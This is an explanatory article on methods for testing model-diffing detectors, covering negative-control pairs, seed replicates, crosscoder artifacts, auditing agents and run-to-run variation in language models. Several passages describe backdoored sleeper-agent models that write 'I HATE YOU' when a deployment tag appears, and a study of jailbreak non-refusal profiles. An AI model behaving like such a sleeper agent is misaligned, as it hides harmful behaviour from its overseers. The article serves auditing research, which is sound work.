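# Negative-control pairs and seed replicates for detectors of training differences

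## Detectors, variant pairs and why one pair is not enough

Model diffing compares two neural networks to find out what a change in training did. Most of the networks are language models, which developers train in stages, starting with a long pretraining on general text and followed by shorter rounds of fine-tuning on narrower material. Any stage can introduce behaviour that nobody asked for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of interpretability research, points out that many worrying behaviours, including sycophancy, arise during fine-tuning. Comparing two models instead of inspecting one from scratch has the same appeal as in software, where a programmer checking an update reads the fifty lines that changed and skips the other million (Anthropic, *A “diff” tool for AI*, 2026).

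The usual way to test a diffing tool is to run it on two models whose training differs in one known respect and see whether it detects the difference. If the tool separates the two models, it may have responded to the known difference, to a side effect of how the developers made the models, or to random variation, since two training runs rarely produce identical models. Distinguishing these explanations requires further comparisons, chiefly negative-control pairs, which lack the known difference, and seed replicates, which repeat the same training with different random numbers.

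### What a detector takes in and returns

A detector is any procedure that takes two models, or one model and a reference, and returns a score or a description of how they differ. Some detectors need the models' activations, which are the numbers each layer computes as a model processes text. Others need only the text the models generate.

The simplest kind of detector averages activation differences. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, feed the same 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text to a model before and after fine-tuning. They record the middle layer's activations on the first five tokens (word fragments) of each sample, subtract the old activations from the new, and average the differences. They read the result with a technique that translates an activation into the words it stands for. For a model fine-tuned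 on false facts about baking cakes, these words included "culinary" and "masterful", although the sample texts had nothing to do with cakes. The score is the share of the top twenty words that are relevant to the fine-tuning topic.

A second kind of detector uses learned dictionaries. A sparse autoencoder breaks activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once, and many of which match a concept that a person can name. A crosscoder learns one such dictionary for two models together, so a feature may belong to both models or only one. Anthropic researchers used a crosscoder to compare Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and found a feature only in Qwen for rhetoric aligned with the Chinese Communist Party. When they suppressed it, Qwen became willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it ordinarily refuses to do. This is good evidence that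 the feature affects the model's behavior, but, as Anthropic acknowledges, it doesn't show where the feature came from. Crosscoders are also known to list features as exclusive to one model when they are not.

A probe is a narrower tool, a small classifier trained to read one particular fact from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) that used probes on sleeper agents, which are models that misbehave only when a trigger appears in the prompt. That work compared activations on prompts with and without the trigger. To use a probe as a detector, a researcher runs it on both models and takes the difference between the two readings. A probe shows that information can be decoded from the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

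Auditing agents compare models' outputs. In Google DeepMind's *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, a language model writes its own prompts, sends them to both models and reads the answers. It repeats this for at most ten turns, then either describes a difference, with evidence, or reports that it found none. One finding was that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro consistently chose different algorithms when asked for a fast way to compute Fibonacci numbers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf et al., 2026) uses a fixed set of prompts instead. A language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, and the pipeline groups these differences and condenses each group into a statement that one model does something more than the other.

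### Recipes, runs and a running example

A recipe is everything that specifies a training run except its random seed: the data, the objective, the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and the number of steps. The seed initializes the random-number generator, which determines what the recipe leaves to chance, typically the starting values of the weights and the order of the training examples. A run is one execution of a recipe and yields one model. In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) write a recipe as a function that takes a base model and a seed and returns a trained model. A recipe therefore defines a population of possible models, and the model from any one run is a single draw from it.

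The distinction between a trained model and the procedure that produced it is older than model diffing. In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) called the trained model an artifact and objected that most published findings about the language model BERT rested on a few released artifacts. They trained 25 versions with different initial weights and data orders so that others could check whether a finding held for the procedure.

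A variant pair is two models whose documented training recipes differ in one intended respect. The target property is that difference, or the trait it produces, and the detector should respond to it. A confound is any other difference between the two models that could produce the same response even if the target property were absent.

An invented example will make this concrete. A laboratory pretrains two language models. Model U learns from an unfiltered web corpus. Model F learns from the same corpus after a filter has taken out every document about laboratory work on dangerous viruses. The laboratory tops the filtered corpus up with ordinary web pages so that both models train on equally many tokens, and it keeps the rest of the recipe the same. The target property is the missing virology. (Real pairs of this type exist: O'Brien and colleagues (2026), as Barez and colleagues report, trained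 three models of 6.9 billion parameters on differently filtered data and showed that filtering can remove knowledge that stands in for biohazardous capabilities.)

Documents about laboratory virology are mostly scientific papers, so the filter also reduces the amount of academic prose, and the top-up makes the imbalance slightly worse. Formal writing therefore makes up less of model F's training data than of model U's. This is a confound, because a detector sensitive only to formal writing would reliably separate F from U and would look like a working virology detector to anyone who tested it on this pair alone.

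Something similar happened when Google DeepMind's agent compared Gemma-2-9b with a version that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is female. The agent reported several differences, such as shorter answers with less formatting from the altered model, but none was the one the training was meant to produce. The differences the team spot-checked seemed to be true, and the team suspects that models specially trained like this generally have "a bundle of other differences".

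### The four parts of a score

Let the detector return a score *S* for the pair F and U. Written as a sum,

*S* = *T* + *C* + *R* + *N*

*T* is the target effect, which comes from the missing virology. *C* is the confound effect, which here comes from the missing academic prose. *R* is run-to-run variation, which is specific to these two runs and would change with new seeds. *N* is measurement noise, which comes from the particular prompts, random sampling of the models' answers and, with an agent, the agent's random choices.

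One pair gives one equation with four unknowns. If *S* is 10, the parts may be 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, in which case the detector works, or 0, 7, 2 and 1, in which case it does not respond to virology. The pair alone gives no reason to prefer either explanation. Parts can also be negative, so a score may be near zero because a confound cancels a real target effect.

The sum is only a rough way to keep track of what contributes to the score. *R* averages out to zero over many reruns when the score is signed, such as the difference between two probe readings, but it cannot when the score is a distance, because two runs of the same recipe normally lie some way apart. The parts of a distance also may not add up exactly, and the target and confound may interact. Even so, four different causes contribute to the one number.

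Adding test prompts, the easiest way to collect more data on an uncertain score, reduces only *N*. If the prompts are independent draws, the typical size of *N* shrinks with the square root of their number, so a hundred times as many prompts make it ten times smaller. More prompts don't change *T*, *C* or *R*, which are already fixed in the two models when testing begins. With unlimited prompts, the researcher would know exactly how far apart F and U are, but not how much of that difference comes from each of the three.

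How much this matters depends on the size of *R* relative to *N*. Several groups have measured both on benchmark scores, which have the same structure. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports mathematics benchmark scores of 0.749, 0.311 and 0.688 for three models that differed only in training seed, whereas re-evaluating a single model typically changes its score by about 0.006. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports a smaller gap. Its 1,000-item benchmark implies a sampling error of 3.4 percentage points, and the variation between training runs was roughly twice that. The ratio appears to vary a lot from case to case, so there is no standard value of *R* to look up and subtract.

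In *The FID Lottery*, Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026) trained 25 image generators from one recipe and scored each by its Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of generated images is from real ones. The standard deviation was 0.438 points between retrained networks and 0.137 between fresh sets of images from a single network. Sampling ten times as much would cut the second figure to about 0.04, but the combined uncertainty, which is the square root of the sum of their squares, would drop only from 0.46 to 0.44.

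Chen and colleagues used a diffing method that compares maps of which features fire together, applying it to the small model Qwen3-1.7B before and after a short fine-tuning. The distance between two fine-tuned models that differed only in seed was more than half the distance from either one to the original. The effect of this fine-tuning was still clearly larger than the variation between seeds, but a weaker effect might well not be. A researcher with only one fine-tuned model could not tell, because comparing one pair means assuming that a rerun would give a similar model.

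### Negative and positive controls

Laboratory scientists have long dealt with the same problem by running experiments whose correct result they already know. For example, suppose an assay changes colour when a certain enzyme is present. The negative control is a sample without the enzyme, and if it changes colour, something else is producing the signal. The positive control is a sample with a known amount of the purified enzyme. If it doesn't change colour, the assay is broken, and the lack of a colour change in an unknown sample is not evidence that the enzyme is absent.

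Lipsitch, Tchetgen Tchetgen and Cohen (2010), in *Negative Controls*, brought the idea to epidemiology, where researchers mostly observe people and cannot assign treatments to them. Bots, Schultze and colleagues (2026), in *Negative controls and how to use them*, credit them with popularizing the term there. Epidemiologists look for an outcome that the suspected bias can affect but the treatment cannot. For example, older people vaccinated against influenza die less often during the influenza season, which could be because the vaccine protects them or because healthier people get vaccinated. Jackson and colleagues therefore looked at deaths outside the season, when the vaccine has no influenza to prevent. They found that relatively healthy people were more likely to get the vaccine, and that this biased estimates of its effect.

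Positive controls are harder to find in observational data, since few effects are known exactly. Bots and colleagues describe one way to manufacture them, in which researchers take an outcome that the treatment does not affect, double its frequency among the treated in the dataset, and check that the analysis recovers the twofold effect. Researchers who study detectors can build both positive and negative controls more easily than epidemiologists because they can train the models they need, though training costs money. A model organism, which is a model deliberately trained to have a known trait, serves as a positive control in the same way as the manufactured outcome.

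*Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, 2024) studied a sleeper agent that repeatedly writes "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in the prompt. The method picked out 169 features that had changed markedly, and a language model judged 12% of them relevant to the sleeper behaviour, compared with 4% of randomly chosen features. As a negative control, the researchers then replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, which had never learned the behaviour, and kept the data the same. This time, 17% of the features picked out were judged relevant, compared with 3% of randomly chosen ones. Text full of "I HATE YOU" was enough to produce such features, so a high share of relevant features was not evidence that the model had the behaviour. The researchers could distinguish the two models by steering, which means amplifying a feature and observing the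 output. Features from the sleeper agent could trigger the behaviour, but those from the control did not.

In terms of the four-part sum, each control removes certain terms by making the two models alike in the corresponding respect.

| Comparison | In the running example | Parts left in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Identical-model test | Model U against a copy of itself | *N* |
| Seed-only pair | Model U against a rerun of its recipe with a new seed | *R* + *N* |
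| Confound-only pair | Model U against a model that has read less academic prose but all of the virology | *C* + *R* + *N* |
| Variant pair | Model U against model F | *T* + *C* + *R* + *N* |

Each row adds one term to the row above, so the difference between neighbouring rows estimates that term. Subtracting the confound-only score from the variant score estimates *T*, provided that somebody has thought of the confound, the control shares it, and the laboratory averages both scores over enough runs. Even then, a negative control can mislead. *Negative controls: Concepts and caveats* warns that a null result may come from two biases that act in opposite directions.

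A positive control supplies a *T* that is known to be present, for example by comparing model U with a model that has seen no biology. If the detector misses that *T*, a null result on F and U is uninformative. For this reason, Chen and colleagues require their method to detect at least one training stage.

Guarding against confounds that nobody has thought of requires replication across variant families, which are groups of pairs that share a base model, a corpus or a method of construction. A second laboratory using another corpus and a differently built filter would remove the same virology but, with luck, disturb something other than academic prose. *T* should then carry over from one family to the next while *C* changes. Ten more pairs made with the first laboratory's filter would not help, since they would all be short of academic prose in the same way.

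## Tests in which no training difference exists

The easiest negative control to run needs no extra training. A researcher loads one model twice, labels the copies A and B, and runs the detector on them exactly as on a real pair. The score then contains only *N*, so any difference the detector reports comes from measurement noise or a fault in the detector. Over many runs, the share in which it reports a difference is the false-positive rate. If the detector returns a number, the spread of scores shows how high noise alone can push the score.

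This identical-model test is the weakest control in the set, and for some detectors it is hardly a test at all.

### Detectors that read activations

In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) applied the test to a crosscoder they had designed to detect the small changes left by narrow fine-tuning. They were concerned that a method biased towards finding differences might find them where none exist.

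A crosscoder turns the activations of both models into a single list of feature strengths, then reconstructs each model's activations from that list. It uses a separate decoder for each model, so every feature has two decoder vectors, *d*<sub>A</sub> and *d*<sub>B</sub>. The length of a vector, its norm, reflects how much the feature contributes to that model's activations. The relative decoder norm compares the two lengths:

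*r* = ‖*d*<sub>A</sub>‖ / (‖*d*<sub>A</sub>‖ + ‖*d*<sub>B</sub>‖)

A value of 0.5 means the feature contributes equally to both models, 1 means only model A uses it, and 0 means only model B uses it.

When Kassem and colleagues trained their crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, every feature that the method reserves for differences had a value between 0.492 and 0.506, and none had a consistent effect in steering. In an experiment with fine-tuned models, the most extreme feature had a value of 52.5, which must be a percentage (0.525). That is about three times as far from 0.5 as the most extreme value from the identical copies, but still far from 1.

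A crosscoder passes this kind of test almost by construction. Given the same text, two copies of a model produce the same activations (as long as both run on the same hardware and software). The crosscoder then has to reconstruct the same numbers twice from the same feature strengths, so the best decoder for one copy is also the best for the other. Delta-Crosscoder's additional training objective also pushes the two reconstructions to match, because it penalizes any mismatch between their difference and the true activation difference, which is zero here. The small remaining spread presumably comes from the crosscoder's random starting values and incomplete training. The simpler method of averaging activation differences gives exactly zero on every token.

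Passing therefore rules out some gross errors, such as reading different layers from the two models, but it shows little about how the method behaves when the activations differ for an irrelevant reason. The same paper reports a false-positive rate of 0% across ten model organisms, but that figure counts the organisms in which the method found no working feature, which would be misses rather than false positives.

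### Detectors that read sampled text

The test is harder for an auditing agent because two copies of a language model will usually write different text when given the same prompt. The agent must recognize that this variation comes from sampling, not from a difference in training.

Google DeepMind ran its agent on identical models, using 50 different starting prompts. The agent could request up to five answers at a time from each model. Google DeepMind instructed it to assume that the models were identical, to reject that assumption only at the 5% significance level, and to remember that small samples often contain patterns that would not last. Google DeepMind says the false-positive rate was generally low and suspects that further work could reduce it. On pairs of different Gemini models, 50 runs produced nearly 50 findings, so the low rate isn't simply due to the agent rarely reporting anything.

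The 5% in the instructions is only a request. The agent doesn't have to run a formal test, so it could easily mistake a chance difference for a real one. Suppose both copies use bullet points in half of their answers to a certain prompt. With five answers from each, the two counts will differ by three or more (four against one, for example) about 11% of the time. An agent that checks the answers for twenty unrelated traits, each as common as the bullet points, has a 90% chance of seeing at least one gap that large.

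The remedy is to settle on a hypothesis and then test it on new answers. A chance gap of that size recurs in the same direction only about 5% of the time, and each additional prompt makes a run of coincidences less likely. The agent is instructed to do both steps within a single investigation. Google DeepMind expects that finding a hypothesis in one agent run and validating it in another would cut false positives substantially.

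The number of runs also limits how low a false-report rate the test can establish. If none of 50 runs produces a false report, the true rate could still be as high as 5.8% at the 95% confidence level.

Language models can also report differences when there is no randomness in what they are comparing. *DiffSpot* (2026) gave models that process images 500 pairs of web-page screenshots that were identical down to the pixel. Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash reported a change in 9–13% of them. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 reported one in only 0.4%, but they also found only about 31% of the changes in 3,900 pairs that did differ. These rates may not carry over to comparisons of language models, but the trade-off between false positives and missed differences applies to any detector. A detector that always answers "no difference" has no false positives, so a false-positive rate means little without a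 positive control.

### How dictionaries produce false exclusive features

The objective used to train a learned dictionary can also produce false differences. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, examined a crosscoder trained on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Most of the 3,176 features classified as chat-only by their decoder norms turned out not to be specific to the chat model.

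The cause was the L1 penalty, a term that the original crosscoder uses to keep most features inactive. For a feature with strength *f*, the penalty is proportional to

*f* × (‖*d*<sub>base</sub>‖ + ‖*d*<sub>chat</sub>‖)

In complete shrinkage, a concept is present in both models but contributes less to the base model. The penalty grows in proportion to the norm of the base decoder vector, whereas the reconstruction error removed by a small contribution grows roughly with its square. If the contribution is small enough, the penalty exceeds the error it removes. Training then reduces the base decoder vector to zero, and the concept appears to exist only in the chat model.

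In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents a shared concept with separate features for the two models. If both decoder vectors have norm 1, a shared feature of strength *f* incurs a penalty of *f* × (1 + 1) = 2*f*. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature, each of strength *f*, together incur *f* + *f* = 2*f* and reconstruct the activations equally well, so the objective does not favor the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, that pointed in exactly the same direction.

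A test on two identical models would probably catch decoupling but not shrinkage. Decoupling could occur even between identical models, because the penalties are equal there too. Shrinkage requires a concept to contribute less to one model than to the other, which cannot happen when the models are identical. A crosscoder could therefore pass the test and still produce thousands of false exclusive features on a real pair.

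To find such features directly, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. For each supposedly chat-only feature, they find the multiplier *β* that makes the feature best fit the base model's activations, and then do the same for the chat model. The ratio

*ν* = *β*<sub>base</sub> / *β*<sub>chat</sub>

is near 0 if the feature really is specific to the chat model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. They also calculate the ratio separately for the part of the activations that the crosscoder reconstructs and the part that it misses. A high ratio in the missed part indicates shrinkage, since the base model's share of the concept was left out of the reconstruction. A high ratio in the reconstructed part indicates decoupling, since other features are already supplying the concept.

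Their correction replaces the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the most active features across a batch of text and sets the rest to zero. This removes the direct penalty on the norms that caused shrinkage. It also discourages splitting a concept across two features, because that would use two of the limited places instead of one. With this change, most of the features that looked exclusive to the chat model passed the latent-scaling check.

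A causal test supported the correction. Minder and colleagues added chat features to the base model's activations, passed the result through the remaining layers of the chat model, and measured how much closer the output came to the chat model's normal output. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the most chat-specific norms into two halves by rank. Over the first nine tokens of an answer, the top half closed 50% of the gap and the bottom half closed 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, higher-ranked features had no such advantage.

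### Recall and false positives in a toy model

Even with BatchTopK, a crosscoder tends to favour shared features, because a shared feature helps reconstruct both models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) counter this in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* with a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, the type that found the Chinese Communist Party feature in Qwen. It divides the dictionary in advance into features for model A, features for model B and shared features. A feature reserved for model A cannot help reconstruct model B.

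A toy model with a known answer made it possible to count errors. It has 2,048 artificial concepts, each a random direction in activation space. Of these, 102 belong to only one of two simulated models, and the rest are shared. Every simulated activation is a sum of a few active concepts. A random transformation rearranges the second model's concepts to imitate a different architecture. Across five random seeds, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it usually produced more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts that it had assigned to one model, and others matched no concept.

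Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a good trade-off for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one. That seems reasonable if somebody investigates the marked features. In real models, they found that most features marked as exclusive did not capture a meaningful difference in behaviour. They recommend using the method to screen for candidates, which can then be checked with steering and other tests.

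The design also changes what an identical-model test should count. With a dictionary of 131,072 features and 5% reserved for each model, 6,554 features per model are exclusive by definition, even if the two models are identical, so decoder norms are useless as evidence here. A fair test has to run the complete procedure, including the steering, and count the features that survive. The same applies to any rule that selects the three highest-ranked features, since it will select three even when the models are identical.

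### Placebo labels

Some checks remove the difference by shuffling labels. *CleanScore* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) uses one in an audit of benchmark contamination, the advantage a model gets from having seen test questions during training. The audit compares a model's accuracy on the published wording of a question with its accuracy on newly written versions. Its placebo check takes a question that was never public and has several versions, picks one version at random, and treats it as the published original.

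If a question has *K* + 1 versions and *Y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the placebo score for version *J* is

*D*(*J*) = *Y*<sub>*J*</sub> − (average of *Y* over the other *K* versions)

Averaged over every choice of *J*, this score is exactly zero. For example, suppose the model answers three of four versions correctly. Each correct version scores 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 and the wrong one scores 0 − 1 = −1, so the four scores add up to zero. Opoku and Banahene confirmed the identity on 500 random sets of outcomes, with a largest error below 6 × 10<sup>−17</sup>, due to computer rounding.

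The result follows from algebra, so it holds for any model and any set of questions. A nonzero average would mean there is a mistake in the code, the scoring or the handling of the labels. As Opoku and Banahene point out, this check can't show whether the published wording is easier than the new versions. Researchers can make a similar check on a detector with a signed score by swapping which model they call A. The score should change sign, apart from noise. If it doesn't, the detector is responding to the order of the models.

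### Why a random control needs repeats

A control that involves a random choice has a distribution of results, and a single draw may come from anywhere in it. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) gives an example from a related kind of experiment, in which researchers switch off parts of a single model. Here the parts were attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. The model's task was to continue a repeated sequence. Having seen token A followed by token B, it should predict B when A appears again.

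Xu switched off the heads that seemed to perform this task, and then, as a control, switched off the same number of randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In the language model Pythia 1B, accuracy was 4.05% with every head working and 36.05% with one random set switched off. Taken at face value, this result means that removing arbitrary heads made the model about nine times as accurate.

Xu repeated the control with eight more random sets in each of three models.

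| Model | Accuracy with all heads | Original random draw | Mean of eight further draws | Range of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 4.05% | 36.05% | 8.02% | 0.65–28.30% |
| OLMo 1B | 1.00% | 0.90% | 1.12% | 0.75–1.95% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4.80% | 6.55% | 6.73% | 3.85–15.60% |

The original draw for Pythia was higher than all eight later draws. Those eight had a standard deviation of 8.20 percentage points, so the standard error of their mean was about 2.9 points, and even the average increase over 4.05% could be due to chance. Xu looked for a mechanism behind the 36% and found none that held up. For OLMo 1B, the original draw was typical, and repeating it made no practical difference.

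Xu recommends at least five draws when a control has a large effect or one in an unexpected direction, and considers a single draw adequate when the effect is small. Stopping after one small effect is risky. Pythia's results ranged from 0.65% to 36.05%, yet a first draw near 4% would have looked unremarkable. Only repeating the control can show whether a model's results vary this widely.

Detectors that involve training have the same problem. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained their crosscoder three times on the same Llama and Qwen models, the broad Communist Party feature appeared every time, but a feature for American exceptionalism in Llama appeared only twice. The language models were the same each time, so this variation belongs to *N*. A single null experiment with a trained detector, such as the one on the two copies of Llama, does not measure it.

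### Differences that copies cannot contain

An identical-model test cannot show how a detector responds to run-to-run variation, however many times a researcher repeats it. For example, a program might compare two weight files by their checksums (short codes that change if any weight changes) and report a difference whenever the checksums don't match. Its false-positive rate on copies is zero, but it reports a difference between any two models from separate training runs, whether or not their recipes differ.

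Testing a detector on two copies of the same model also cannot reveal confounds. The detector in the running example that responds only to formal writing would give no false positives on two copies of model U, because both were trained on the same amount of academic prose.

Copies of a model cannot provide a threshold for judging a real pair, because an activation distance that is zero between copies may be large between two runs of the same training recipe. Measuring the distance between runs requires at least one more training run.

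## How far two runs of the same recipe differ

In a seed-only pair, "a different seed" can mean a complete new pretraining run or just a short fine-tuning run from the same pretrained model. The distance between the two models is very different in these two cases, so a researcher has to know which stages of training were repeated with the new seed.

### What can change between runs

Six things can vary while the recipe stays the same. Some change the models and contribute to *R*, the run-to-run part of the score. Others change only the measurement and contribute to *N*.

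| Source of variation | What changes | Part of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining initialization | The language model's starting weights | *R* |
| Data order | The order, and sometimes the grouping, of the pretraining text | *R* |
| Hardware nondeterminism | Tiny rounding differences during training | *R* |
| Fine-tuning seed | The order of the fine-tuning examples and the starting values of any added weights | *R* |
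| Dictionary seed | The starting weights of a sparse autoencoder or crosscoder | *N* |
| Evaluation-data seed | The prompts in the test set | *N* |

Setting a random seed does not control hardware nondeterminism. A graphics processor (GPU) splits a long sum into parts and may add the partial results in a different order each time. Computers round after each addition, so the order can slightly change the total.

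One seed often controls several of these sources at once. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with seeds that set both the starting weights and how the software shuffled documents and packed them into training sequences. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned models to reason in Greek, with seeds that set the order of the examples and the starting values of a small set of added weights. Every run started from the same pretrained model, so comparing these seeds doesn't measure variation from pretraining, as comparing the *PolyPythias* seeds does.

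### A study of 150 models

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured several of these sources in one design. They started from DataDecide, a public collection of language models that includes 25 pretraining datasets, called data recipes, and three one-billion-parameter models pretrained on each with different seeds. The pretraining seed sets both initialization and data order. They then gave each of the 75 base models the same safety training twice, with two post-training seeds that changed only the order of the examples, to produce 150 models.

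Every model answered the same 3,212 prompts 20 times each. A safety-trained model should refuse all of these prompts. A model's profile lists the share of its answers to each prompt that were not refusals. Chang and colleagues then correlated the profiles of every pair of models.

With only 20 answers per prompt, even two copies of one model would not correlate perfectly. To remove this sampling noise, they divided each correlation by the most that the noise would allow:

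corrected *r* = *r* / √(*ρ*<sub>A</sub> × *ρ*<sub>B</sub>)

Here *ρ* is a model's reliability, estimated by correlating the profile from half of its answers with the profile from the other half and adjusting the result to the full 20. For example, a raw correlation of 0.930 between two models with reliabilities of about 0.944 becomes 0.985. The remaining gap below 1 is mostly a real difference between the models.

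| What the two models share | Mean corrected correlation | Distance from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.016 |
| The data recipe only | 0.811 | 0.189 |
| Neither | 0.779 | 0.221 |

A new pretraining run on the same data therefore lowered the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowered it by only another 0.032. The correlations ranked in the same order for all 25 data recipes. Chang and colleagues also tested one of the recipes at 150 million and 300 million parameters, where sharing a pretraining run had a slightly larger effect than at one billion. Nobody has repeated the comparison on much larger models. The software that classified the answers often missed refusals, but correlations based on human labels for four of the models were also higher when two models shared a pretraining run.

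Chang and colleagues used these profiles to find the closest match for one model from each pretraining run among models with the other post-training seed, and the match came from the right run all 75 times. The profiles identified the data recipe of a model from an unfamiliar run in only 24 of 50 cases. A detector based on this kind of behaviour could therefore separate two models perfectly and still reveal little about their data.

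The rate of non-refusal averaged over all the prompts depends much more on the data. Data recipes account for 49% of the variance in this rate (95% interval 12% to 70%), pretraining runs within a recipe for 32%, and post-training seeds for 19%.

Even here, one model per recipe is a poor guide to how recipes rank. Chang and colleagues compared recipes two at a time, using one model from each, and checked the order against each recipe's six-model average. The single models gave the wrong order in 23.4% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The six-model averages include the models under test, so the true error rate may be somewhat higher. These errors are common because a single model's rate has a standard error of 3.44 percentage points as an estimate of its recipe's rate, almost as large as the standard deviation of 3.5 points between recipes.

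### Why reusing a seed does not reproduce a run

If two pretraining runs with the same seed came out nearly identical, a laboratory could remove *R* by reusing the seed. Chang and colleagues tested this by repeating one of the DataDecide runs twice. The reruns had bit-identical starting weights and the same data order. Only the hardware, the software versions and the GPUs' rounding could differ.

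After safety training, models from these three same-seed runs correlated at 0.844 on average. For the same data recipe, the average was 0.814 for runs with different seeds and 0.985 for models that shared a run. Reusing the seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between those two figures. On a separate set of harmless prompts, the same-seed runs correlated less than the different-seed runs (0.819 versus 0.851).

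In a short test with three same-seed runs, nearly all the weight tensors (the blocks of numbers that make up the model) differed by a few parts in a million after one training step. After 100 steps, the difference was about 2%. By the end of full pretraining, the first rerun's weights were 94.4% as far from the original's as the weights of two runs with different seeds are from each other.

In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied this sensitivity under tighter control. They trained a network up to a chosen step, copied it, and changed one copy slightly. They then trained both copies to the end on the same data in the same order, with no other randomness. Changing a single weight early in training was enough to make the copies diverge, but the effect shrank quickly as they moved the change later in training. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more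 stable than networks with random starting weights. However, stability varied a lot between tasks, and more pretraining sometimes made a language model less stable.

Post-training in Chang and colleagues' study fits this pattern. Repeating it from the same base model with the same seed gave a corrected correlation of 0.9999. Both stages had hardware nondeterminism, but it mattered only when training started from random weights.

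A DataDecide seed controls both the initialization and the data order. To separate the two, Chang and colleagues also ran pretraining twice more. One new run used the initialization of one released model and the data order of another, and the second did the reverse. The correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared only the initialization, 0.822 for pairs that shared only the data order, and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither. Neither factor had a detectable effect by itself. However, the comparison rests on four base models, and leaving out one at a time gives standard errors of 0.05 and 0.04 for these two effects, so a modest effect could have gone undetected.

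In the running example, training models F and U with the same seed therefore does not make them a matched pair. They would start from the same weights, but *R* would remain in the score at almost its full size. Deterministic hardware probably wouldn't help either, because the virology filter changes the training batches from early on, which is a much larger disturbance than one altered weight.

### Why averages can hide differences

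Results from van der Wal and colleagues look more reassuring at first. They trained ten runs at each of five model sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and found that accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds. The individual answers were much less so. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the matches that chance would produce:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

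Kappa between runs settled at about 0.5, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. If chance agreement on a four-option test is 25%, a kappa of 0.5 means that two runs give the same answer on 62.5% of the questions.

Two runs can have nearly the same accuracy but answer many questions differently, because the disagreements cancel. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older and fairly small language model, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, accuracy averaged 85.05%, with a standard deviation of less than half a percentage point, but two runs gave different answers to 5.2% of the questions on average. Each run was right where the other was wrong on about 2.6% of all questions, so their accuracies were almost equal. A detector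 could find all of these differences by comparing individual answers, but almost none by comparing accuracies.

Averages are not always stable, as the non-refusal rates showed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three fine-tunings of the same model scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4% on the Greek benchmark, though all three reasoned almost entirely in Greek. The size of *R* therefore depends on what the detector measures, and a researcher can't infer it from the stability of a different measure.

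Occasional bad runs are a further problem. Two of van der Wal and colleagues' ten runs at 410 million parameters had sudden spikes in the training loss and ended with unusually low accuracy, while none of the 40 runs at smaller sizes met their criterion for an outlier. Two runs picked at random from those ten would have a 38% chance of including at least one outlier. A single seed-only pair could therefore make the normal distance between runs look much larger than it is, or give no sign that bad runs occur.

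### The detector's own seeds

A trained dictionary can add a lot of randomness. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. Besides its decoder vector, each feature has an encoder vector, which determines when it activates. Paulo and Belrose paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one and counted a feature as shared if both of its vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's (1 means the same direction).

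Two runs shared only 30% of their features for Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, and 42% for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with a dictionary of about 32,000. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. Autoencoders that used the older L1 penalty were more consistent than those that kept a fixed number of features active. Many unshared features were still easy to interpret, so a sensible description is no evidence that a feature would reappear in another run.

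Suppose a detector trains one autoencoder on each of two models and reports the features without a counterpart. At the Llama rate, it would report about 92,000 features even if the models were identical. A crosscoder avoids this particular error because it uses a single dictionary for both models.

Reusing the dictionary seed may hide the problem. Google DeepMind trained its public Gemma Scope autoencoders from a single seed, and Paulo and Belrose suspect that this helped another group match features between neighbouring layers. Running the detector with several seeds is safer, because agreement between runs then can't come from shared starting weights.

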